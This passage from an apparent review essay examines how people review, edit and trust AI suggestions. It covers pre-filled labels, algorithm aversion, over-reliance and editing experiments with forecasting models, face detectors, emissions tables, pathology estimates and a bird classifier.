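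The experts gave a low agreement rating, 1 or 2 out of 5, to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They revised their own scores in 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% with correct outputs. Judged only by their revisions, the experts would seem barely able to tell good output from bad (d′ of about 0.15), but their agreement ratings give a d′ of about 1.1.

The experts were revising their own scores, so if they thought the system was wrong, the sensible response was often to do nothing. The small difference in revisions therefore doesn't mean that they failed to act on what they noticed. The direction of the revisions is more informative. Only 17% of the revisions made in response to planted errors moved towards the false score and away from the right one, which is about 11 of 312 ratings. With correct outputs, experts made a helpful change in 16% of all 960 ratings.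 In an annotation tool with pre-filled labels, by contrast, a reviewer who has doubts but does nothing leaves the model's error in the record.

The experts missed more than half of the planted errors, including 45% of those that were four points off, even though the instructions warned them that the assistant could be wrong. When the system's assessment had not been altered, seeing it made their scores more accurate, with the average error falling from 0.87 to 0.73 points. No group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so part of this gain may come from having a second look.

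Some studies use one number to measure both noticing a possible error and acting on it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, counts "unnecessary correction or doubt" about an error-free output as under-reliance. Someone who hesitates over a good sentence but keeps it loses some time, whereas rewriting it may make the text worse.

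### People choose which cases to edit

Evaluations of editing should compare the accuracy of the same answers before and after the edits. Comparing edited answers with unedited ones can mislead, because people don't choose cases to edit at random. Suppose a user edits the labels of the 30 hardest photographs out of 100, raising the number of correct labels among them from 12 to 18. The classifier was right on 63 of the other 70. The edited labels are 60% accurate and the unedited ones 90%, so editing looks harmful although it produced six more right answers.

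The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked people to predict students' ranks in a mathematics test with the help of recommendations. Participants who could adjust the recommendations were less likely to change those with large errors than those with small ones. The adjusted predictions therefore started out closer to the truth, and would compare well with the unadjusted ones even if the adjustments did nothing.

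One solution is to let people propose edits and then block some of them at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where managers can override an algorithm's prices on products they think they can improve. The experiment involved 32,000 products, and the researchers studied only overrides that a company measure predicted would do relatively badly. Blocking these raised profits on average. Since managers had proposed an override for every product in the comparison, their choice of products could not explain the difference.

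This method shows whether people's edits are worth keeping, but not how being able to edit affects their judgment of the answers they leave unchanged. They may accept those answers more readily if they feel in control.

### Randomly assigning the power to edit

To measure the whole effect of allowing edits, researchers can randomly assign people to three groups that judge the same photographs. The first group works unaided, the second sees the model's predictions and can accept or reject them, and the third can also edit. The comparison has to include every case, even those nobody edited. Researchers should report results separately for cases where the model's first prediction was right and cases where it was wrong. Splitting them by the last prediction would reintroduce selection bias, because users help produce that prediction.

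Comparing people who had the AI's help with an unaided group shows whether the help changed anything, and separating the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong shows where. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points over an unaided baseline on 46 questions that the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. Reporting only the average gain across all the questions, roughly 10 points, would have hidden this difference.

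Outside the laboratory, a decision may determine whether anyone learns the right answer. If a reviewer clears a skin lesion and nobody takes a biopsy, the clinic may never learn whether it was a melanoma. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) addresses this selective labels problem with a method that randomly selects the cases in which the decision-maker sees an AI recommendation.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested the effect of editing in a randomized experiment, although participants edited plans rather than classifications. An AI assistant drafted step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, and 121 of the 248 participants could edit them. Three of the plans were correct and scored 5 out of 5 for quality, but their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 among participants who could edit. Of the three flawed plans, one improved slightly, from 2.0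 to about 2.3, one got slightly worse, and one showed no reliable change. Editing also did not make people better at judging the plans. Most participants in both groups trusted both the flawed plans and the correct ones.

The effect of editing may have been somewhat worse than these averages suggest, because the researchers excluded four participants who produced more than three low-quality plans. Only one of the AI's own plans was low-quality, so only people who could edit could be excluded this way. The experiment also had no group that wrote plans without the AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better on their own.

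## Does control over a model make people use it more or trust it less?

In experiments, people were more willing to use a forecasting model when they could change its answers, but people who corrected a detector's mistakes trusted it less than people who only pointed them out. Both findings could be true, because the first is about use and the second is about trust. The experiments also differed in when people judged the model, how much they could see of its errors, and what the researchers had told them about it.

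### Choosing a model that can be adjusted

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues looked for a way to reduce algorithm aversion. Their participants forecast a number rather than choosing a category: they read nine facts about a real American high-school student, such as the student's favourite subject, and estimated the student's percentile on a standardised maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same nine facts, and participants knew that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

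In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory each made 20 forecasts. They earned a bonus of $5 if their average error was within five percentiles, and a dollar less for every further five. Before starting, three groups chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. If they chose the model, the first group could not change its forecasts, the second could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group made no choice and saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own. The second study had 816 online participants, a top bonus of 50 cents, and tighter limits on changes.

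| Changes allowed | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 32% | – |
| Study 1: up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 4.7 |
| Study 1: any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| Study 2: none | 47% | – |
| Study 2: up to 10 percentiles each | 71% | 5.0 |
| Study 2: up to 5 percentiles each | 71% | 2.6 |
| Study 2: up to 2 percentiles each | 68% | 1.3 |

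In both studies, the groups that could change the model's forecasts had smaller average errors and earned more than the group that couldn't. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to more people using the model. People in the group that couldn't change the forecasts were no worse at forecasting, but more of them relied on their own estimates, which were less accurate than the model's.

The fourth group in the first study also stayed fairly close to the model, although they were not required to. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who did not see the model's forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the group anchored on the number they saw first.

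People may want control over another person's forecasts as well as an algorithm's. In a supplementary experiment, some participants could use a model's forecasts, and others could use those of a previous participant who was not an expert. Being able to adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person's from 21% to 41%.

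### Why two percentiles were enough

People who can adjust a model's forecasts by at most two percentiles can do little to improve them. Even someone who always moved the forecast in the right direction could reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. Yet people were about as willing to choose the model with this limit as with a limit of 10 percentiles.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it. They had expected people to tolerate an imperfect model better if they could correct suspected mistakes, and a small allowance seems to have been enough. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, so a limit of 5 would have restricted them little. A limit of 2 should have felt tight, but people didn't use all of that either, which surprised the researchers.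 Since participants chose before making any forecasts, they may have been responding to the idea of having control without considering how much they had.

The studies tested only limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so fewer people might use the model with a limit of 1, and more might use it with a limit of 20.

This result is hard to apply to a classifier because people cannot adjust a label by two percentiles. Changing "Summer Tanager" to "Cardinal" discards the model's answer. The closest equivalent in these studies is the right to change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, which did not always improve accuracy. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Of those who could change 10 forecasts freely, 77% chose the model, compared with 47% of those who could change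 none, but the first group was no more accurate. This was partly because some people who chose the model made large changes to its forecasts.

### What people chose after using the model

In the third study, 818 online participants made 10 forecasts by an assigned method, learned their average error, and then chose a method for 10 more. They could earn up to 50 cents in each round. In the first round, half had to submit the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. For the second round, everyone could choose to use the model's forecasts alone, their own forecasts alone, or the model's forecasts with adjustments, which were limited for some participants and unlimited for others.

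More than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some way, even though they had just learned how large the errors were. Of those who had adjusted within the limit, 53% chose to do so again, as did 51% of those who had adjusted freely. Among people who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% gave up that right and chose the model alone, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged. Those who had been able to adjust also thought better of the model relative to themselves.

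That comparison is not quite fair, as Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge. People who had to submit the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they received no feedback on how well they could forecast. They could also blame only the model for errors, whereas people who had adjusted its forecasts were partly responsible for the result.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts did not make them more accurate. In the first round, where the researchers assigned the methods at random, people who adjusted the forecasts freely made larger errors than people who had to accept them. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who adjusted within the limit, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 for people who adjusted freely, and 24.5 for people who used only their own forecasts. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance.

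### Control over the answer and control over the model

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the work on adjustable predictions, a form of outcome control, and compared it with process control. Outcome control gives people a say in how a model's predictions enter the final decision. Process control lets them decide how the model is built, by choosing either its learning algorithm or its input factors. The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do short tasks for pay.

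The replication only partly confirmed the effect of outcome control, and Cheng and Chouldechova stress that such results are hard to reproduce. Choosing the training algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but changing the inputs did not. People who had both outcome and process control were no more willing to use the model than people who had only one. This fits the idea that a little control is enough, but the result for changing the inputs suggests that not every kind of control works.

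In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students in Germany forecast share prices. Without any control, 44% chose the algorithm, compared with 69% when they could adjust each forecast by up to €5 and 58% when they could decide how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment. With only about 50 people in each group, both the increase from 44% to 58% and the gap between 58% and 69% could be due to chance. The students also knew that sentiment mattered less than the algorithm's other three factors. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that control over inputs has no effect.

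The effect of letting people adjust predictions carries over to other forecasting tasks. In a preregistered experiment, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51% chose to use them, compared with 74% when they could adjust each one by up to 50 bikes. Average error fell from 128 bikes to 110, and it was 100 in a third group that saw the predictions and could change them freely. The model's average error was about 80, so most participants would have done better by accepting all its predictions.

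Still, 68 people beat the model, and all but one of them had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct the model's shortcomings. But some of them were probably lucky, because someone whose answers stay close to the model's can easily beat it by chance over 20 predictions.

Sele and Chugunova used the student-forecasting task but had people choose between an algorithm and another person of equal accuracy. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time even when they could not adjust the forecasts. Letting people adjust the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points, a much smaller effect than in the studies where the alternative was to work alone. Letting them adjust also raised their confidence in their submitted predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, although their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

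### Correcting errors lowered trust

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, studied a task much closer to classification. They told 153 online participants that a system was drawing a box around each human face in a set of photographs. In fact, the researchers had prepared all the boxes themselves. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 images, and 18 of the 90 contained an error, either a face without a box or a box around something else.

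All participants had to say whether the system had handled each image correctly. About half could also correct the errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds, and made them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly updated. They told the others that the research team would receive their answers after the last round.

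Within each group, the system's accuracy either rose from 70% to 80% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 80% to 70%. The total number of errors was always the same, and the corrections did not affect them.

In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who corrected the system trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not it improved after their corrections. The researchers had expected trust to rise if the system improved and fall if it didn't. Trust was measured as average agreement with three statements, for example that the system "performs reliably". Being able to make corrections explained 4.9% of the variation in trust (a generalised eta squared of 0.049), or a difference of roughly 0.45 standard deviations between the groups. People who made corrections also gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy after each round, with an effect size of 0.035. Both effects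 are modest, but neither is likely to be due to chance.

A lower estimate of the system's accuracy may be closer to the truth. The true average was 80%. If people without editing had estimated 88% and people with editing 81%, editing would have corrected overconfidence. If the estimates had been 79% and 72%, editing would have made people too pessimistic. Honeycutt and colleagues tested whether the groups' estimates differed, but not which group was closer to the true accuracy, so their result doesn't establish whether the loss of trust was justified.

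A later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust...* (2026), presents three experiments on tasks with objective and subjective answers. When a task had an objectively correct answer, giving feedback once again lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, whether or not the system improved. Identifying a bird or a melanoma also has an objectively correct answer, although that answer is usually harder to recognize than a face.

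### Can both findings be right?

People may be willing to use a system they trust less if they can correct its mistakes. Suppose someone has to draw boxes around the faces in 100 photographs, and a detector gets 80 of them right. They may prefer to do the whole job by hand if they can't edit the detector's boxes, but if they can, it saves them most of the work, even if they think it is only 70% accurate. Honeycutt and colleagues did not let participants choose between using the detector and working alone, so their experiment can't show whether the drop in trust would have reduced use.

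Timing could also explain some of the difference between these results, but it can't explain all of it. In the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose the model before seeing any of its forecasts, whereas participants in the face-detection experiment judged the system after repairing it. In the third forecasting study, people also gave their opinions after using the model, and those who had been able to adjust it had a higher opinion of it, relative to themselves, than those who had not.

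A more important difference may be what people knew about the errors while they were editing. The student forecasters had to guess when to adjust the model and learned only their average error, after the first round. In the face-detection task, the errors were obvious, and people who corrected them spent more time and effort on them than on the images the system got right. Honeycutt and colleagues think this extra work made the errors stand out more in people's memories. Noticing the errors could not have been enough, because people who did not correct them also had to identify them.

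This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers did not ask people how many errors they remembered. Making corrections also took more work, and only the people who made them had to wait between rounds, so they may simply have found the system more annoying. A better test would add a group that does just as much work on images the system got right. If that group's trust fell by the same amount, the errors would not explain the drop.

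People may also have felt let down because the system did not seem to learn from them. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Emphasising an algorithm's ability to learn made them less reluctant. People in the face-detection experiment were promised that the system would learn, and a third of them saw errors fall from nine in the first round to three in the last.

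Participants who saw the system's accuracy improve agreed more strongly that it had used their corrections properly than participants who saw constant accuracy. But Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that the improvement reduced the loss of trust, so disappointment can't easily explain the whole loss. The experiment had only about 25 people for each combination of editing and accuracy pattern, however, and could have missed a moderate difference.

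The salience explanation seems the most promising of these, and if it is right, the effect of editing should depend on expertise. A birdwatcher who can tell a Cardinal from a Summer Tanager will notice many of the classifier's mistakes while correcting them, much as people did with the faces. A beginner is more like the student forecasters, changing answers without knowing whether the original was wrong. Editing might lower the expert's opinion of the classifier but leave the beginner's unchanged or even raise it. It is unclear how far these results apply to systems where people change features or rules, since both experiments tested only changes to individual outputs.

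### Why neither result shows better calibration

In the forecasting studies, most people made one choice that applied to all 20 forecasts, and accuracy improved because the model forecast better than they did. The same preference for an adjustable model would reduce accuracy if the model forecast worse than people did. Suppose the model's average error is 18 percentiles, people's own is 25, and letting people adjust the model raises the share who use it from 32% to 76%. If they leave its forecasts almost unchanged, the average error falls from about 22.8 to 19.7. If the model's error were instead 25 and people's 18, the same rise in use would increase the average error from about 20.2 to 23.3.

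People's adjustments are a better test of whether they can tell good forecasts from bad ones. If they can, changing the bad ones should make the final answers more accurate than the model's. In the third study by Dietvorst and colleagues, limited adjustments made no reliable difference to accuracy, and free adjustments made first-round forecasts less accurate. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people neglected large errors, which is the opposite of what they would do if they could tell good forecasts from bad ones.

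The face-detection experiment has a different problem. People could already tell right outputs from wrong ones, so editing could do little to help them tell the two apart. Honeycutt and colleagues excluded anyone who correctly judged less than 75% of either the right or the wrong outputs, and this removed only 4 of the original 157 participants. Participants also never had to rely on a box they could not check for themselves, so the lower trust ratings can't show whether they would have accepted fewer wrong predictions or rejected more right ones.

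Trust also did not clearly follow the system's recent performance. People noticed whether the system had improved or got worse, and editing made no detectable difference to whether they noticed. They had good reason to trust the system more for future use after a final round at 90% accuracy than after one at 70%, but trust ratings did not differ reliably between the three accuracy patterns.

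## Why do reviewers leave wrong pre-filled labels unchanged?

An organisation may build a large labelled dataset by having a model pre-fill every label and paying people to confirm or correct them. This can save time. In the video experiment by Gutiérrez and colleagues, having the model fill in the segments reduced the average time people took per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146. But if a reviewer overlooks a wrong label, it stays in the data and looks the same as one that somebody carefully checked.

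Survey organisations have the same problem when one clerk turns written answers into codes and another checks the codes. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012) explain in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* that checkers who can see the first code detect too few errors. Checkers who can't see it miss fewer, but checking without the first code costs more, is harder to run and has errors of its own.

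Beck and colleagues drew on that work to explain why reviewers accept wrong suggestions from AI. People try to save mental effort and rely on shortcuts, such as judging a system by its first few answers. They accept more from a source they like or trust, and they expect a system to follow some logic, even where its errors are random. Even a reviewer who thinks about the answer may anchor on the suggested value and adjust it too little. Reviewers also may not know that the label is wrong.

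These explanations suggest different remedies. Making corrections easier should help if reviewers are avoiding effort, and hiding the label until they have answered should help if they are anchoring on it. Neither will help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognize the error, such as those who can't tell a Cardinal from a Summer Tanager.

### An experiment with emissions tables

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a statement of what the company's greenhouse-gas emissions were, "according to the AI", for a certain year and scope. The scope is the category of emissions counted, which can be direct emissions, those from purchased electricity, or other indirect ones. Participants had to mark each statement as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the statements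 themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

They varied three things independently, which gave eight conditions:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type in the correct one or did not.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

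Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions in random order, four wrong and three right, and only these counted towards the results.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Having to type the correct figure leads to fewer corrections | Supported: fewer corrections, more undercorrection, less overcorrection |
| The first three suggestions affect how people treat the rest | Not supported: no meaningful difference on any measure |
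| Attitudes to AI affect accuracy and corrections | Supported: people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors |
| A bonus improves accuracy | Not supported: accuracy did not rise |

The extra work had a small effect, which Beck and colleagues call a "weak tendency". The extra work did not reduce accuracy, which was 68% among people who had to type corrections and 66% among those who didn't (p = 0.028). When the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time spent, the difference in accuracy disappeared, but people who had to type still made fewer corrections and fewer overcorrections.

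Accuracy rose by 2 points, so the fall in overcorrection must have outweighed the rise in undercorrection. If undercorrection rose by 3 points, for example, overcorrection must have fallen by about 9. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more reluctant to reject suggestions, whether right or wrong, and there is no sign that it made them worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

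Correcting a label in this experiment took a single number, usually visible in the table, and the task ended after ten tables. Beck and colleagues suggest that the effort of correcting labels might matter more in a longer task. They recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a label takes no more work than accepting it.

### Some errors were too hard to recognise

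People caught some kinds of error much more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong scope. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen listed those rules. If the four kinds of error are weighted equally, the average undercorrection rate is about 33%.

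People had even more trouble with one right suggestion, which only 21% accepted. To recognise it as right, they had to know about two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Since only three of the scored suggestions were right, this table alone probably added about 26 percentage points to the overcorrection rate. It may also help explain why reluctance to reject figures didn't reduce accuracy.

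People spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds), so they don't seem to have slowed down for the wrong ones. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have failed because the task was hard and people were already doing their best, or because the bonus was too small or seemed out of reach.

Money did reduce over-reliance in a task that anyone can solve with enough patience. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI with a typical accuracy of 80% suggested an exit. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the maze was larger and so harder to check, and fewer when a correct answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a strategic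 choice rather than an inevitable result of how people think. This may apply less well to emissions tables, because people can find a mistake in a maze by retracing the path, but a reviewer who doesn't know an accounting rule won't learn it by rereading the table.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made anyway, or whether the suggested figures acted as anchors.

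### Do people who distrust AI make better reviewers?

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably.

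This result is weak grounds for hiring sceptics, because the mix of suggestions favoured them. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57%, against 43% for someone who accepted everything. Suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 30%. On these seven tables, the sceptic would average 68% and the enthusiast 64%. If the model were right 90% of the time, the sceptic would average 65.5% and the enthusiast 69%. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so a trait that accompanies scepticism, such as a habit of reading carefully, could explain the result.

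### Suggested labels in a subjective task

Reviewers often have to label things for which there is no single right answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotes from community conversations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from discussions in New York about Covid-19 and 20 possible labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote in each condition. One group worked without suggestions. The others saw labels chosen by GPT-4, shown as a list below the quote, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as highlights on the form itself, which the paper describes as pre-filled.

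Without suggestions, a majority of the five people independently chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the presentation. The share chosen by all five rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form highlighted the labels, and rose by less with the other two presentations.

Saving clicks can't be the only reason people follow suggestions, because those who saw the suggestions as a list still had to find and tick each label themselves. For them, ignoring a suggestion was less work than following it. Trust in AI specifically doesn't seem to explain much either, since people relied heavily on the suggestions whether or not a note named the source. Anchoring is a plausible explanation, but the suggestions may also have reminded people of labels they had overlooked, which is easy to do with 20 options.

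Schroeder and colleagues also showed another group suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, for the same quotes. Comparing the labels from the two assisted groups would help separate these explanations. If the suggestions served only as reminders, both groups should have chosen much the same labels.

Without GPT-4's suggestions, the majority applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, making it the least common personal reason for vaccine decisions. When people saw the suggestions as a list, the number rose to 19, level with the second most common reason. A health department reading the assisted labels might conclude that data mattered much more to this community than the unaided labels indicate.

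The assisted labels also made the models look better. Researchers often score a model against human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases where a label applies and rarely applies it elsewhere. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions in a list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The models' labels had not changed, so the scores rose only because people's labels had moved closer to them. High agreement between reviewers is also poor evidence of quality here, because they all saw the same suggestions.

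People did not work faster with suggestions either. They spent 54 seconds per quote without suggestions, 66 with highlights and about 78 with a list, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw them felt more confident in their answers but did no better on the questions that checked whether they understood the task.

### Experts who gave up a right answer

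In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The experts first made estimates without the model, and two weeks later they judged the same images with a real model's estimates on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

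Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for a type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (7%), an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching wrong advice. In another 29, right advice led an expert to correct a mistake. By this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, but it made the estimates more accurate on average. When experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

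The 7% is a share of all the judgments. It must be higher as a share of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, which is the denominator used for relative self-reliance. With 140 such cases, for example, it would be 27%. But some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, especially for images near the 25% line. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't show how many of the 38 changes the model caused.

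Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, as there were 19 with the time limit and 19 without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it, but this difference could be chance because there were so few cases and the errors varied so widely. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the model under time pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it), a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on the model less, which would protect them from bad advice but also reduce the benefit they got from good advice.

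Over all the images, the experts' final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on their own first estimate and 0.44 on the model's. Rosbach and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, but averaging two imperfect estimates is often the sensible thing to do. If neither source tends to be too high or too low and their errors are independent, the best weight on the model is

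expert's mean squared error ÷ (expert's mean squared error + model's mean squared error)

Suppose an expert's typical error is 14 points. The best weight to give the model is 0.66 if the model's typical error is 10 points, and 0.33 if it is 20. A weight of 0.44 would be too low in the first case and too high in the second, so we can't identify a bias from the weight alone.

The experts seem to have been selective about when they followed the model. Its estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates their ability to recognise good advice. An expert who made a large error at first might well have moved closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to the model's better estimate, without considering the advice at all. The weight of 0.30 on worse advice still suggests that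 the experts could not disregard it completely.

### When is it reasonable not to check?

If a model is usually right and checking takes time, a careful reviewer will knowingly let some errors through. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who has no biases and chooses how much effort to put into checking an AI's output. Reduced to a choice between checking and not checking, their condition is that a check is worthwhile when

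(1 − p) × φ × (V × w − R) > C

where p is the chance that the AI is right, φ the chance that a check catches an error, V how much more a right answer is worth to the worker than a wrong one, w the chance that the worker's own answer is right, R the cost of redoing the task, and C the cost of checking.

Suppose checking a label takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. Redoing the label takes two more minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the reviewer would give up ten minutes to avoid a wrong label. Each caught error is then worth 10 × 0.9 − 2, or 7 minutes. If the model is right 80% of the time, a check gains an average of 1.12 minutes before subtracting the minute it takes, so it is worth making. If the model is right 90% of the time, a check gains only 0.56 minutes, less than it takes, so the reviewer should accept the label unchecked.

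A better model can therefore lead to worse data. The reviewer checks every label from the 80% model and leaves about 6 wrong in every 100, but checks none from the 90% model and leaves 10 wrong. Huang and colleagues find the same thing in their more general model, where small changes in a worker's ability or in the AI can make the worker abruptly start or stop checking.

Leaving a label unchecked may be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for the employer. If a wrong label does a hospital the equivalent of 100 minutes of lost work, checking the 90% model saves the hospital the equivalent of about 7 minutes per label, far more than the minute it takes. To solve this problem, the hospital would have to make checks easier or give the reviewer a greater stake in the result. Telling the reviewer about automation bias would not solve it.

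The model by Huang and colleagues makes checking look safer than it is because it assumes that workers never change a right answer to a wrong one, but real reviewers do. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong labels but spoils 5% of right ones. Checking then improves the data only if fewer than about 92% of the pre-filled labels are right. If 98% are right, checking 1,000 labels would fix 12 and spoil 49, so it would do harm even if it took no time.

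### How to tell a reasonable shortcut from a bias

One way to test whether reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit is to vary both. Reviewers who weigh them should check more when errors are more common or more serious, or when checking gets easier. The people solving mazes behaved this way when the size of the maze or the payment changed. In the emissions experiment, people who had just seen three wrong figures treated the next seven much like people who had seen three right ones, though they had reason to be more suspicious. This looks less like careful weighing, although some of them may not have noticed the errors, and three figures are not much evidence about a system.

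Another way is to give different reviewers different suggestions for the same item, as in the earlier example with video boundaries, but only after they have worked out their own answers. The effort of working out an answer then can't explain any difference between their final answers, because they have already made that effort. The suggestions' influence might still be reasonable if the source is usually good, so researchers need to compare the amount of influence with how much weight the source deserves.

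Anchoring is clearest when a suggestion deserves no weight. Rosbach and colleagues recount that Tversky and Kahneman first demonstrated it by showing people an irrelevant value, which moved their estimates towards it. Researchers could test for the same effect in pre-filled labels by telling reviewers, truthfully, that a computer had picked some of the labels at random. If those labels still influenced the answers, neither trust in the model nor its past accuracy could justify their influence.

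## Do people catch more errors when they choose where an image classifier looks?

Nguyen and colleagues found that people who could choose which parts of a photograph a classifier used caught no more of its wrong predictions than people who couldn't. They tested this with CHM-Corr++, the bird-identification tool that changed its label from Summer Tanager to Cardinal when it also used the beak. Having this choice might have helped because a reviewer who can't tell the two birds apart might still notice the label change.

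### How the classifier picks a species

CHM-Corr++ adds an editing screen to CHM-Corr, a classifier that Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen introduced in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022). CHM-Corr assigns a photograph to one of 200 bird species. It first retrieves the 50 most similar training photographs and matches their patches with those of the new photograph. It then scores each of the 50 by selecting the patches that seem most important, measuring how similar each one is to its match, and adding up the five highest similarities. Finally, it predicts the most common species among the 20 highest-scoring photographs.

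When a user selects patches, the classifier uses them instead of its own, ranks the same 50 candidates again and takes a new vote. For example, the top 20 might contain nine Summer Tanagers and seven Cardinals when only the body counts. If adding the beak replaces three of those Summer Tanagers with Cardinals, Cardinal wins ten to six.

With each prediction, the user sees five training photographs of the predicted species, with boxes marking the patches that matched. In the experiment, one group saw only this fixed explanation for the original prediction. The other group could also select patches as often as they liked and see the resulting prediction and explanation. Both groups then accepted or rejected the original label.

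### Four in ten wrong predictions accepted

The participants were 18 machine-learning experts, mostly master's and doctoral students. They made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20, and some completed several batches. The researchers drew the photographs from a set of 600, half of which CHM-Corr had classified wrongly, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. People who could edit did so about twice per photograph.

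| | Fixed explanations | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 20 decisions | 28 | 42 |
| Correct decisions | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right predictions accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The difference in overall accuracy between fixed explanations and editing could easily be due to chance (p = 0.749). Over-reliance was about 40% with fixed explanations and 41% with editing. Discrimination was also nearly the same, with a d′ of roughly 1.30 without editing and 1.35 with it.

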